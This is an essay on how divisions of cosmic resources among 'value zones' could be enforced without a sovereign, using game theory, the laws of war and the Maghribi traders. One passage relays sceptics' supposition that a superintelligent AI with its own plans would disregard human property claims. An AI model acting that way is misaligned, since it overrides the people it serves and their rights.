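# Keeping order among value zones without a sovereign: reciprocity, reputation, coalitions and polycentric governance

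## What value zones are and what would have to be enforced between them

A value zone is a region, or a share of resources, that one group governs according to its own values under an agreed division. The idea comes from a small and mostly recent literature about the long-run future, in which the resources are often stars and galaxies. Writers in this literature turn to zones when they doubt that people will ever agree on what a good future looks like, because each group could at least build its own version somewhere. The division would still have to be enforced, and the groups may have no ruler over them to do it. Merchants, villages and cities have handled similar problems with reciprocity, reputation, private judges, boycotts and shared rules, but whether any of these would work for value zones is an open question.

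### Why divide at all

People could still disagree about values after careful reflection. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that anyone who tries to improve their values by thinking has to choose how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far from their present views they are willing to end up. If no fact settles those choices, two careful people can choose differently and reach different values. Some people will also refuse to reflect in this way. For example, someone whose deepest commitment is to protect their family has little reason to trust a process that might lead them to abandon it.

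Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) sketches one way to divide resources among different values. People with local values (Nardo calls them "mundane") want things that a modest amount of matter can supply, near Earth and fairly soon, such as weekends, children, the admiration of friends, and the preservation of holy places like Jerusalem or the Ganges. People with expansive values ("exotic") want as much as possible of something, such as total wellbeing, and don't much mind where or when it comes about. Most people hold some of each. The essay proposes giving nearby resources to the local values and distant ones to the expansive values. The cosmos would then form shells around the Earth, with ordinary life, without its atrocities, in the middle and stranger things further out.

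In the essay's example, a side scores 100 for holding all of the resources it prefers and 1 for holding all of the other kind. An even split of both kinds gives each side 50.5. The stratified division gives each side 100, and two standard solutions from bargaining theory (Nash's, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's) both select it. Each side has little motive to breach this division at first. If the expansive side also seized the nearby resources, its score would rise from 100 to 101, while the local side's would fall from 100 to 0. But the motive could grow if preferences changed. If the local side came to value distant galaxies as highly as its home, seizing them would raise its score from 100 to 200.

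Nardo finds this outcome attractive but does not expect it. The rough odds are 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the division happens, 45% that the two camps still want different resources by then, and 30% that the division lasts. Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, or about 17% without the last factor. Nardo thus seems to see persistence as the weakest part of the bargain. One of the threats Nardo lists is "Contracts unenforceable": agreements made today might not bind whoever exists in the far future, and holders whose values change will try to take what they have come to want. Nardo admits that the multiplication is naive, and the individual figures are guesses.

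A more legal version of the idea appears in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, that humanity delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. People divide up space only afterwards. They receive claims on space resources and may sell them, so someone who cares little about distant galaxies can exchange them for things on Earth. Rules against slavery and torture would bind every owner. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the auction of galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington.

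Sceptics doubt that such a claim would be worth anything, because a property right is an entry in somebody's register and holds only as long as somebody with force stands behind it. The Aztecs had gold but a weaker army than the Spanish, who took it. A superintelligent system with its own plans for the universe, the sceptics argue, would have even less reason to respect a human title deed. They allow that several AI systems might recognise one another's holdings, since recognition often takes fewer resources than war, but they see no reason why those systems would include human owners in the arrangement. This objection is serious for zones whose owners are weak, but much less so for zones whose owners are strong and roughly equal, because it grants that such owners could have something like property with no ruler over them.

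Owners in the *AI 2040* scheme would rely on AI systems for protection rather than protect themselves. As Alexander describes it, before anyone settles the stars, people hand what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, including the final say over nuclear weapons, to AI systems they are very certain they can trust. The space supplement also suggests putting an AI enforcer aboard every colonising probe. Nardo leaves open whether there would be an enforcer.

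### What would need enforcing

Borders are the most obvious thing to enforce, but present law gives them little support. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies. Under the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement, extracting resources does not inherently count as appropriation, but China and Russia have declined to join, as the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) finds no legal system that claimants could turn to if one violated another's territorial rights in space. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* therefore lists resolving property disputes, allocating property in advance and limiting weapons among the things to decide early.

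Unclaimed resources are harder still to protect, because an empty star system has no owner to notice a trespass, whereas a border has one on each side. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes what could follow if groups may keep whatever they can grab and defend. They would race, and might burn a good part of what they reached to push more probes closer to the speed of light. Nobody knows how much such a race could waste, but it would favour groups that want only to acquire and consume.

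A zone could also do damage without trespassing. The extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical and scientifically uncertain collapse in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. A rule against triggering it differs in kind from a rule about borders because no injured party would be left to retaliate after a breach.

Bargains between zones would also have to be enforced. Forethought imagines Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure, because Andy values it. In return, Andy runs copies of Earl. From a great distance, a computer full of hedonium looks much like a computer full of Earls, so Earl may have no way to check. If news that Andy has cheated does reach Earl, it arrives two million years late, and Earl has been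 spending resources on hedonium the whole time. The delay between a breach and the injured party learning of it is the detection lag. A related difficulty arises with anything the zones want in common, such as scientific research or defence against aliens, because each zone would prefer that the others contribute.

Universal prohibitions would be the most awkward rules to enforce. If a zone fills itself with suffering, no other zone loses territory or trade, and the victims live inside the offending zone. Outsiders would have to care enough to make sacrifices to stop it, and they would have to agree on what to forbid. Separating the zones also does not help people whose values concern what happens inside other zones. One reader who commented on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias are intolerable to others, since one person may see wild nature as full of suffering while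 another would find a fully AI-managed environment torturous. Nardo replied that people who hold such views usually care about scale and would care far more about distant resources than about Earth. But Nardo had no good answer for someone who cannot accept any suffering on Earth, and conceded that disputes over sacred sites, such as the Temple Mount, pose the same problem.

### Hobbes's claim, and a game that expresses it

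The familiar remedy for such problems is a sovereign, an authority that can compel every party and that none can defy. A national government roughly fits this description within its own territory. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar authority on a larger scale, an artificial superintelligence with the narrow duties of the minimal state described by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

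The alternative is a self-enforcing institution, a set of rules that each party finds it worthwhile to follow, and to help enforce, given that the others do. Driving on the customary side of the road meets the first condition, since nobody gains by being the exception. The second is harder to meet, because punishing a cheat usually leaves the punisher worse off in some way. Many arrangements that people call leaderless also contain a good deal of authority, but it is scattered. This is called polycentric governance, which means rule by many decision centres that are formally independent, overlap in their tasks and take account of one another. A metropolitan area with separate city councils, water boards and school districts is an example.

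In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that agreements need a common power to enforce them. Otherwise, whoever keeps his side of an agreement first has no assurance that the other party will keep his. Hobbes thought words were too weak to restrain ambition and greed, so any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement. Without a sovereign, he argued, people live in a war of all against all, by which he meant a constant readiness to fight as well as actual fighting. His argument implies that agreements among value zones will fail unless some power can compel all of the zones.

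*Leviathan* also contains support for the view that order is possible without a sovereign. Hobbes observed that kings live in this condition towards one another, with their weapons pointed at each other, and that their subjects' industry survives it. He also used an argument from reputation to answer the "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that a known covenant-breaker cannot count on any confederacy to take him in.

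The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the study of cooperation, expresses Hobbes's worry in numbers. Two zones each choose whether to cooperate (respect the border, honour the bargain) or defect, without knowing the other's choice.

| | Zone B cooperates | Zone B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Zone A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Zone A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

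If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more either way, and B faces the same choice, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Taking turns defecting while the other cooperates is also worse than steady cooperation, because it averages 2.5 per round for each party instead of 3.

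Hobbes is right, then, if the game is played only once. He may not be if it is repeated, because a zone that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation later. How much that later loss matters depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives today to a payoff one interaction later. It combines impatience with the chance that the relationship ends. If a zone values a payoff at the next interaction at 95% of the same payoff now, and sees a 10% chance that there will be no next interaction, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. For a discount factor *d*, a payoff of 3 at every interaction from now on is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). This is 30 when *d* is 0.9 and 6 when *d* is 0.5. Because discounting here is per interaction rather than per year, zones that deal with each other once in a millennium must look a thousand years ahead to take even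 the next payoff into account.

These payoffs are a convention, and they overstate how much contented zones gain by cheating. Cheating here raises a side's payoff from 3 to 5, whereas a successful seizure in Nardo's example raises it from 100 to 101. The payoffs probably also understate the harm of conquest, because a zone that gets 0 in one round still plays the next, and a conquered zone may not.

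### Few, powerful and rarely in contact

Most of the evidence on order without a sovereign comes from traders, villagers and cities. These tend to be numerous, modest in strength and in frequent contact, but value zones may be none of these.

There may be only a few zones. Nardo's two clusters of values could, in the simplest case, mean two owners, and an early lead could also reduce the number. *How to make the future better* raises the possibility that whoever grabs the solar system's unowned resources gains a lasting superiority over everyone else. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock rivals out of space. With few zones, few bystanders could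 judge a dispute, pass on a warning or join a boycott. But a scheme that gives claims to billions of people could produce an enormous number of zones, if the holders keep what they receive.

Value zones may be able to do serious harm, and some may be much more powerful than others. Alexander imagines an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one at 100%. After ten years the American economy is about nine times larger than it would have been at China's rate, and could crush its rival. The governments in *AI 2040* respond by confining the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so the gap is not inevitable. A large neighbour also need not be dangerous if holding territory turns out to take far fewer resources than seizing it.

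The zones may also rarely interact. Forethought notes that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, those in nearby galaxies might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. Firewalls could also limit contact deliberately, even between close neighbours. Nardo wants them to stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, partly so that people living ordinary lives there can still find those lives meaningful, and partly so that nobody further out can tempt or persuade them.

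Distance matters far less for a division of the Earth or the solar system, where a radio signal takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune. Zones there could trade daily, watch one another continuously and quarrel over the same scarce orbital slots. The United States and China in *AI 2040* are already in this position, as two powerful states in constant contact. The first divisions would probably be nearby, since people can reach the rest of the solar system long before another galaxy. A mechanism that fails between galaxies might still work between nearby zones.

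## Reciprocity between two parties, and what long gaps do to it

Two zones with no ruler over them can still punish each other by ceasing to cooperate, which needs nobody's permission. This is called bilateral punishment when only the injured party does it. It deters a zone from cheating if that zone values the cooperation enough and would lose it soon enough. Neighbours who trade every day can meet both conditions fairly easily. Zones in different galaxies would need patience on a scale unprecedented in human history.

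### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

The harshest form of this threat is a strategy called grim trigger. A zone that follows it cooperates until the other side defects, and then defects forever. Suppose zone B follows it in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. If zone A always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) at a discount factor of *d*. If A cheats, it gets 5 once. B then defects in every later round, A can do no better than defect too, and A gets 1 each time. Cheating is therefore worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation pays at least as well when

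3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs the same steps give

*d* ≥ (temptation − cooperation) / (temptation − defection),

where temptation is the payoff for cheating a cooperator. With these numbers A gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it holds back if all the later rounds together matter to it at least as much as the present one.

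The threat is credible because once both sides expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. But a single accident or misread signal ends cooperation for good.

Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. If A cheats once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5, then 0 while B retaliates, then 3 again. Compared with steady cooperation, A gains 2 and then loses 3, so the threat of retaliation deters it only if *d* is at least 2/3. A must therefore be more patient for this threat to work than for the harsher one.

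Tit-for-tat also handles accidents badly. If both zones follow it and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. A zone with a discount factor above 2/3 would do better to overlook the lapse than to retaliate. But the threat of retaliation starts to deter defection at that same discount factor, so two patient zones that understood each other would have reason to doubt each other's threats.

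### The folk theorem

Punishments of other lengths can do better, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, worked out how much they can achieve. If the game repeats without end and the parties are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any set of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that gives each party more than it could secure if the others did their worst to it. In that equilibrium, every threat is worth carrying out when the time comes.

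With two parties, the theorem requires little else except that each can see what the other has done. With three or more, it also requires what Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality, which roughly means that the parties' payoffs can vary independently. The others can then reward a party that accepts a loss to punish a cheat. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can hurt a cheat without being hurt equally.

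In the proof for two parties, each side responds to a breach by holding the other to its worst outcome for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreement. If either stops punishing early, the count starts again. An older approach was to threaten reluctant punishers with ever longer punishments, but this can fail when parties discount the future. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 a round while the cheat gets 0. The punisher must face a stronger threat to keep punishing, whoever carries out that threat must face a stronger one still, and punishments far enough in the future hardly count.

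The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely, because permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the parties are. The bargains it allows can also be unfair. Suppose B always cooperates while A cheats in every second round. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, and B may put up with this because it would get only 1 if cooperation broke down completely. Sufficiently patient zones could sustain this arrangement just as they could an equal one.

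### What people and states have done

The best-known evidence for reciprocity comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Specialists submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. Cooperation also did well in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation, in which successful programs became more common. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed this result to the simulation's limited set of strategies, which left no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence about what zones would do if they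 could choose any strategy.

Experiments with people test the threshold more directly. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) surveys 15 papers and pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects. In each repeated game, the same two subjects played together, and after each round the game continued with a known probability, which served as the discount factor. Subjects then played new repeated games under the same rules. The table gives the share who cooperated in the opening round.

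| | Discount factor below the threshold | Discount factor at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

The threshold clearly matters, but about half the subjects above it still defected. The gap widened with experience mainly because people learned to defect where cooperation could not last. Two zones might have only one relationship, with no practice games, so the first row may be the most relevant to them.

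Cooperation also varied a great deal between experiments above the threshold, and was very low in one where the loss from being cheated was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. The threshold formula leaves out the victim's payoff because it assumes that each side is sure of the other's strategy, but people who aren't sure worry about being cheated. A stricter condition is that a party would still cooperate if it thought the other equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect always. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. In the seventh repeated game, 56% of subjects cooperated where the stricter condition held and 16% where it did not. But Dal Bó and Fréchette also found little cooperation in some experiments that met the stricter condition. The simple threshold is probably too low for zones that stand to lose a great deal by trusting the wrong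 neighbour.

States at war resemble value zones more closely than laboratory subjects do, since they are few and powerful. They also have no higher sanction to call on, because they are already fighting (Morrow 2009, *The Laws of War as an International Institution*). *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) explains compliance with the laws of war largely by reciprocity, with each side holding back because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification did not change how non-democracies behaved.

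States have mostly kept the rules on chemical weapons and mostly broken the limits on attacking civilians, while their treatment of prisoners has varied from war to war. Morrow found that compliance was lower on average where individuals had more scope to commit violations. A soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own initiative, but he can hardly launch a gas attack alone. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy has to guess whether a violation was policy or indiscipline, and retaliating in kind may punish a government for something it tried to prevent. The same problem would arise with a value zone that has billions of free inhabitants.

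*Gaming the Laws of War*, legal scholar Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's later book in The New Rambler, illustrates the argument with German prisoner-of-war camps in the Second World War. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the prisoner treaties, and Germany largely followed them in its treatment of Western prisoners. It did not extend that treatment to prisoners from the Soviet Union, which had not ratified them. But the contrast is doubtful evidence for reciprocity, because the Nazi leadership planned a war of annihilation in the east and had its own reasons for letting Soviet prisoners die. The prospect of losing the other side's cooperation restrains a party less if its values favour that side's destruction. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* describes research on whether these laws change behaviour as conflicting. His survey experiment gave qualified support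 to the view that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

### From rounds to years

Armies at war meet constantly and often learn of a violation within days. Zones may have to wait much longer, and the discount factor has to reflect this. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which a party discounts the future. It adds the party's impatience to the yearly chance that the relationship ends for some reason other than cheating, such as the destruction of one side or a change in what it wants. If the parties deal with each other every *G* years, and each sees at the next meeting what the other did at the last, the discount factor is

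*d* = e^(−*rG*).

At *r* = 0.01, or about 1% a year, the discount factor is 0.61 for a gap of 50 years and 0.37 for a gap of 100 years. Grim trigger therefore works with a 50-year gap but fails with a 100-year one. The longest workable gap at that rate is 69 years.

Many bargains between zones would run continuously, like a promise to use a star in a certain way. The important delay is then the detection lag, *L*. Treat the payoffs as yearly flows. Steady cooperation brings 3 a year forever, which is worth 3/*r*. A cheat gets 5 a year until the other side finds out and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth

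(5/*r*)(1 − e^(−*rL*)) + (1/*r*)e^(−*rL*).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4e^(−*rL*), and so when e^(−*rL*) is at least one half. Taking logarithms gives the condition

*rL* ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

For a party with no impatience, e^(−*rL*) is the chance that the relationship survives the lag. Such a party has reason to stay honest if there is at least an even chance that the other side will still be there, and still cooperating, when news of a breach arrives.

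News cannot travel faster than light, so distance sets a minimum lag, and with it a maximum for *r*:

| Distance | Shortest possible lag | Highest workable *r* per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sun to Neptune | 4 hours | about 1,500 (no practical limit) |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.24 years | 0.16 |
| Across the Milky Way | roughly 100,000 years | 0.000007 |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 0.00000028 |

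Within the solar system, distance does not prevent reciprocity, although concealment could. Reciprocity between neighbouring stars is manageable for a party about as patient as an ordinary long-term investor, because at a discount rate of 3% a year the longest workable lag is 23 years. Beyond that, the parties' patience has to grow in proportion to the distance between them.

Better payoffs lengthen the lag a zone can tolerate, but only slowly. In general, *rL* must not exceed the natural logarithm of (temptation − defection)/(temptation − cooperation). Suppose cheating raises a contented zone's payoff only from 100 to 101, while a breakdown would cut it to 50. The limit on *rL* rises from 0.69 to about 3.9. The loss from a breakdown is now 50 times the gain from cheating, yet the longest tolerable lag has grown less than sixfold.

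### Earl and Andy

The last row of the table applies to Earl and Andy, who trade hedonium for copies of Earl. Forethought observes that such time lags slow down a tit-for-tat strategy. According to the formula, Andy would have to be patient enough to make up for this, with an *r* below about 2.8 in ten million per year. A rate of 1% a year is 36,000 times too high. The stricter test, which allows for doubt about the other side's strategy, lowers the limit to about 2 in ten million.

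These figures assume that Andy's loss begins as soon as Earl stops. That is reasonable here, because the hedonium is near Earth and Andy values it wherever it is. If Andy wanted something that Earl had to send him, such as scientific discoveries, transmissions already under way would keep arriving for 2.5 million years after Earl stopped sending. This would in effect double the lag and halve the limit on *r*.

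Very patient and durable agents could meet even this condition. An agent need not care less about a benefit because it comes later, and an artificial system might have no impatience at all. Durability is harder, because even a perfectly patient Andy would need a better than even chance that the relationship survives 2.5 million years, about eight times as long as our species has existed. If Earl's side and Andy's side each face an independent yearly risk of collapsing or changing their minds, the two risks add up, so each would have to be below about 1.4 in ten million. For comparison, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.

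Engineering might make up some of this shortfall. In its proposal for AI enforcers, Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software (programs with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification) may make near-perfect reliability possible. The same techniques could keep a zone's values fixed for millions of years, which physics doesn't seem to rule out. But nobody could learn from experience whether a system had a failure rate of one in ten million per year, and Earl would have to trust Andy's system as well as his own. Engineering therefore helps most when the two can inspect each other's systems thoroughly enough to justify that trust. Agents who can do that may not need reciprocity, because they might do better to verify each other's promises directly, or to merge their decision-making on the matter, than to rely on a threat that takes millions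 of years to carry out.

Patience also doesn't help Earl if he cannot tell from Earth which of the two Andy is running. Andy could let the copies send letters home, but a machine able to run Earl could presumably also forge his letters. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that patient parties can often cooperate even when they see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. Their central condition is that breaches by different parties leave statistically different traces. If Andy's cheating leaves the same traces as his honesty, Earl has no evidence on which to base a punishment, and the detection lag is in effect infinite.

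### The last contact

All these calculations assume that the relationship has no known end. For some zones it will have one, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies apart, and eventually no signal from one will reach the other. This would affect zones beyond our local group of galaxies, but not Earl and Andy, because gravity binds Andromeda to the Milky Way.

A known last round threatens cooperation through backward induction. Nobody can punish a breach after the last round, so both sides defect in it. In the round before, both know that defection is coming whatever they do, so they defect then too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed and known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. People don't play this way from the start, but Dal Bó and Fréchette call a collapse of cooperation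 towards the end a hallmark of games with a known length.

Receding galaxies would lose touch gradually. Messages would take longer and longer to arrive, and the discount factor would shrink as the lag grew. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example of a game that never ends but whose discount factor declines towards one half. When the temptation payoff is 5, the example's other payoffs put the threshold for cooperation at 0.6. The discount factor must eventually fall below that, so the parties defect from the first round, however slow the decline. When the temptation payoff is 4, the threshold is 0.5, the discount factor stays above it, and cooperation can last. Between galaxies that are losing contact, the lag grows without limit, so the discount factor of any party with a positive *r* would fall towards zero, below every threshold.

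Backward induction has exceptions. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that a long but finite game can support almost all the outcomes that the folk theorem allows, under fairly weak conditions. The main condition is that the single-round game has more than one equilibrium, and that each party prefers some equilibria to others. The parties can then use the choice of equilibrium at the end as a reward or a punishment. Suppose two zones will finally choose between two technical standards, and that both get 4 if they adopt the first, 1 if they adopt the second and 0 if they choose differently. Either common choice is self-enforcing. They can agree to adopt the first standard if neither cheated in the round before, and the second otherwise. A cheat would gain 2 and then lose 3, so a discount factor of 2/3 is enough to keep both honest. The plain prisoner's dilemma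 has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't allow this kind of reward or punishment, but real zones would probably have several kinds of business with each other.

A second exception arises when one party is unsure of the other's options, motives or behaviour. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that this uncertainty can make cooperation rational in a finite game. If A thinks B might be committed to tit-for-tat, even a selfish B gains by acting as if it were, until the game nears its end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in the laboratory and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

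One of Fudenberg and Maskin's proofs shows roughly how much doubt is enough. Suppose *N* rounds remain, neither side discounts future payoffs, and A believes with probability *p* that B is committed to grim trigger. If A cheats now, it gets at most 5 in this round and 1 in each of the other *N* − 1 rounds. If A cooperates until B defects, it gets 3*N* from a committed B, and at worst 0 followed by 1 in each later round from an uncommitted one. Cooperation is better whenever *p*(2*N* + 1) is greater than 5. A 1% chance that B is committed is therefore enough to sustain cooperation while at least 250 rounds remain. With 40 rounds left, the chance must be about 6%. Rare contact thus weakens this exception, because zones that meet once in a million years would have few rounds left even when they had millions of years of contact ahead.

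Uncertainty about when contact will end may also help zones cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can be enough to make cooperation possible. Two zones might well have slightly different estimates of the end date and be unsure of each other's.

These exceptions protect cooperation before the last contact. They do little for a bargain like Earl and Andy's between galaxies that will become causally disconnected, because each side would want the other to keep the bargain after that point, when neither could learn of a breach. Forethought notes that, on plausible cosmological theories, the vast majority of lives might be lived after the disconnection. For that part of the bargain, each zone would have to rely on the other's own reasons for keeping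 its word, or on commitments that both had made irreversible before they separated.

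## Shared reputation: the Maghribi traders and punishment by third parties

Two zones that seldom deal with each other may still deal often with other zones. If those others also stop cooperating with a cheat, the cheat loses more, and sooner. This is called multilateral punishment. It works only if news of a breach reaches parties the breach did not harm, and if they have a reason to act on it. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, a group of medieval merchants who seem to have met both conditions. But they also had courts, and historians disagree about how much the courts mattered.

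### Goods in another man's hands

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west (North Africa west of Egypt, plus Sicily and Spain) who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Most of what historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat, or Old Cairo. People left old papers there instead of throwing them away, in case they contained the name of God. Many of these papers were business letters.

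A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell goods in Palermo could sail with them, or he could avoid the cost and danger of the voyage by sending the goods to an agent. The agent unloaded the ship, paid the customs and the bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell and to whom. He could also steal, either by reporting a lower price than he had received and keeping the difference, or by claiming that the sea had ruined goods that arrived intact. The voyage took 13 to 50 days, some ships never arrived, and captains pilfered cargo, so the merchant often could not tell theft from bad luck. Earl has much the same difficulty with Andy. A merchant who expected theft would not hire an agent at all, and both would lose a profitable trade.

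Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the Maghribis solved this problem by forming a coalition. In his account, members hired only one another as agents, passed on news about cheats, and never hired an agent who had cheated a fellow member. An agent who stole from one merchant would therefore lose the business of all of them.

### Why a merchant would join the boycott

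A merchant has no obvious reason to refuse to hire an agent who cheated someone else, and that agent may be the best in Palermo. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that merchants do have a reason, one that doesn't depend on anger or loyalty, because they would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest.

In the model, each merchant hires one agent at a time, and there are more agents than merchants. The agent holds the goods, so he can always take his wage, *W*. He can also keep the goods, which brings him a larger sum, *c*, but then he loses the job. At the end of each period, the two must part with probability *s* for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade. In each period, an unemployed honest agent finds a new merchant with probability *h*. To keep the algebra short, suppose that an unemployed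 agent earns nothing. As before, *d* is the discount factor.

Suppose nobody ever hires a cheat. Cheating then brings *c* and nothing afterwards. Let *V* be what a job is worth to an honest agent, and *U* what his prospects are worth when he has none:

*V* = *W* + (1 − *s*)*dV* + *sdU*

*U* = *hV* + (1 − *h*)*dU*

The first equation adds this period's wage to the discounted value of the next period, when the agent may or may not still have the job. In the second, he either finds work now or waits a period. Honesty pays if *V* is at least *c*. Solving the equations for *V* turns this into a condition on the wage:

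*W* ≥ *c*[1 − *d*(1 − *s*) − *dsH*], where *H* = *h*/(1 − *d*(1 − *h*)).

The merchant has to pay the agent a fraction of what the agent could steal. The fraction is small if the agent is patient and separations are rare. It also falls as *h* rises, because an honest agent who can expect to be rehired has more to lose by cheating.

The wage would have to be higher if cheats could also find work. If other merchants ignored past conduct, they would hire a cheat as readily as anyone else, and the lowest workable wage would be the one above divided by (1 − *dH*). For example, suppose the agent can steal 10, the discount factor is 0.9, the chance of forced separation is 20%, and an honest agent has a 50% chance of finding new work.

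| Situation | Lowest wage that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| Honest agent, and no merchant hires cheats | 1.16 |
| Known cheat, and no other merchant would hire him | 2.80 |
| Any agent, and merchants ignore past cheating | 6.40 |

If an agent's work is worth 5 a period to a merchant, he will hire one at 1.16, the wage needed with the boycott, but not at 6.40, the wage needed without it. The boycott therefore makes the trade possible. It also gives each merchant a reason to take part, because he would have to pay a known cheat 2.80 and an honest agent only 1.16. The cheat costs more because he expects nobody else to hire him when this job ends, so he has less to lose by stealing again. No merchant has to think the cheat is dishonest by nature, and nobody has to punish merchants who hire him.

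This reasoning depends on forced separation. If *s* were zero, an agent who stayed honest would never need a second employer, so both kinds of agent would cost 1.00 and merchants would have no reason to prefer the honest ones. It also depends on merchants' expectations of each other, because a merchant gains by shunning cheats only if he expects the others to shun them too.

Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, found a gap in this account. Suppose an agent cheats his merchant and no other merchant can see it. The merchant has no reason to expect worse from this agent than from a stranger, and replacing him takes trouble, so he keeps him. Agents foresee this, and they all cheat. Merchants will keep up the boycott only if replacing an agent takes no trouble or if every merchant can observe every agent, and Harbord doubts that either was true of the Maghribis.

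The repair comes from Greif's own reports that the traders shunned a cheat until he compensated his victim, then took him back. If the compensation at least equals the gain from cheating but is less than what the cheat would lose from permanent exclusion, he will pay it and the victim has a reason to demand it. This also gives merchants a motive to invent thefts. The Maghribis may have limited false claims through another custom, which allowed anyone to cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating. Compensation also does less damage than permanent exclusion when bad luck looks like theft. In Harbord's analysis, trade collapses under permanent exclusion once enough agents have a bad name.

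### What the letters show

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, denied that the coalition existed. They found no letter documenting it, and they pointed out that Maghribi merchants could go to a Jewish court first and then appeal to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many merchants also worked through legal partnerships that set out each partner's investment and share of the profits, and when accounts were due.

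Greif answered with counts in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). The documents reflect thousands of agency relations but include fewer than six court documents that might concern a dispute between merchant and agent. About 75% of agency relations had no legal contract, and less than 1% of the documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind.

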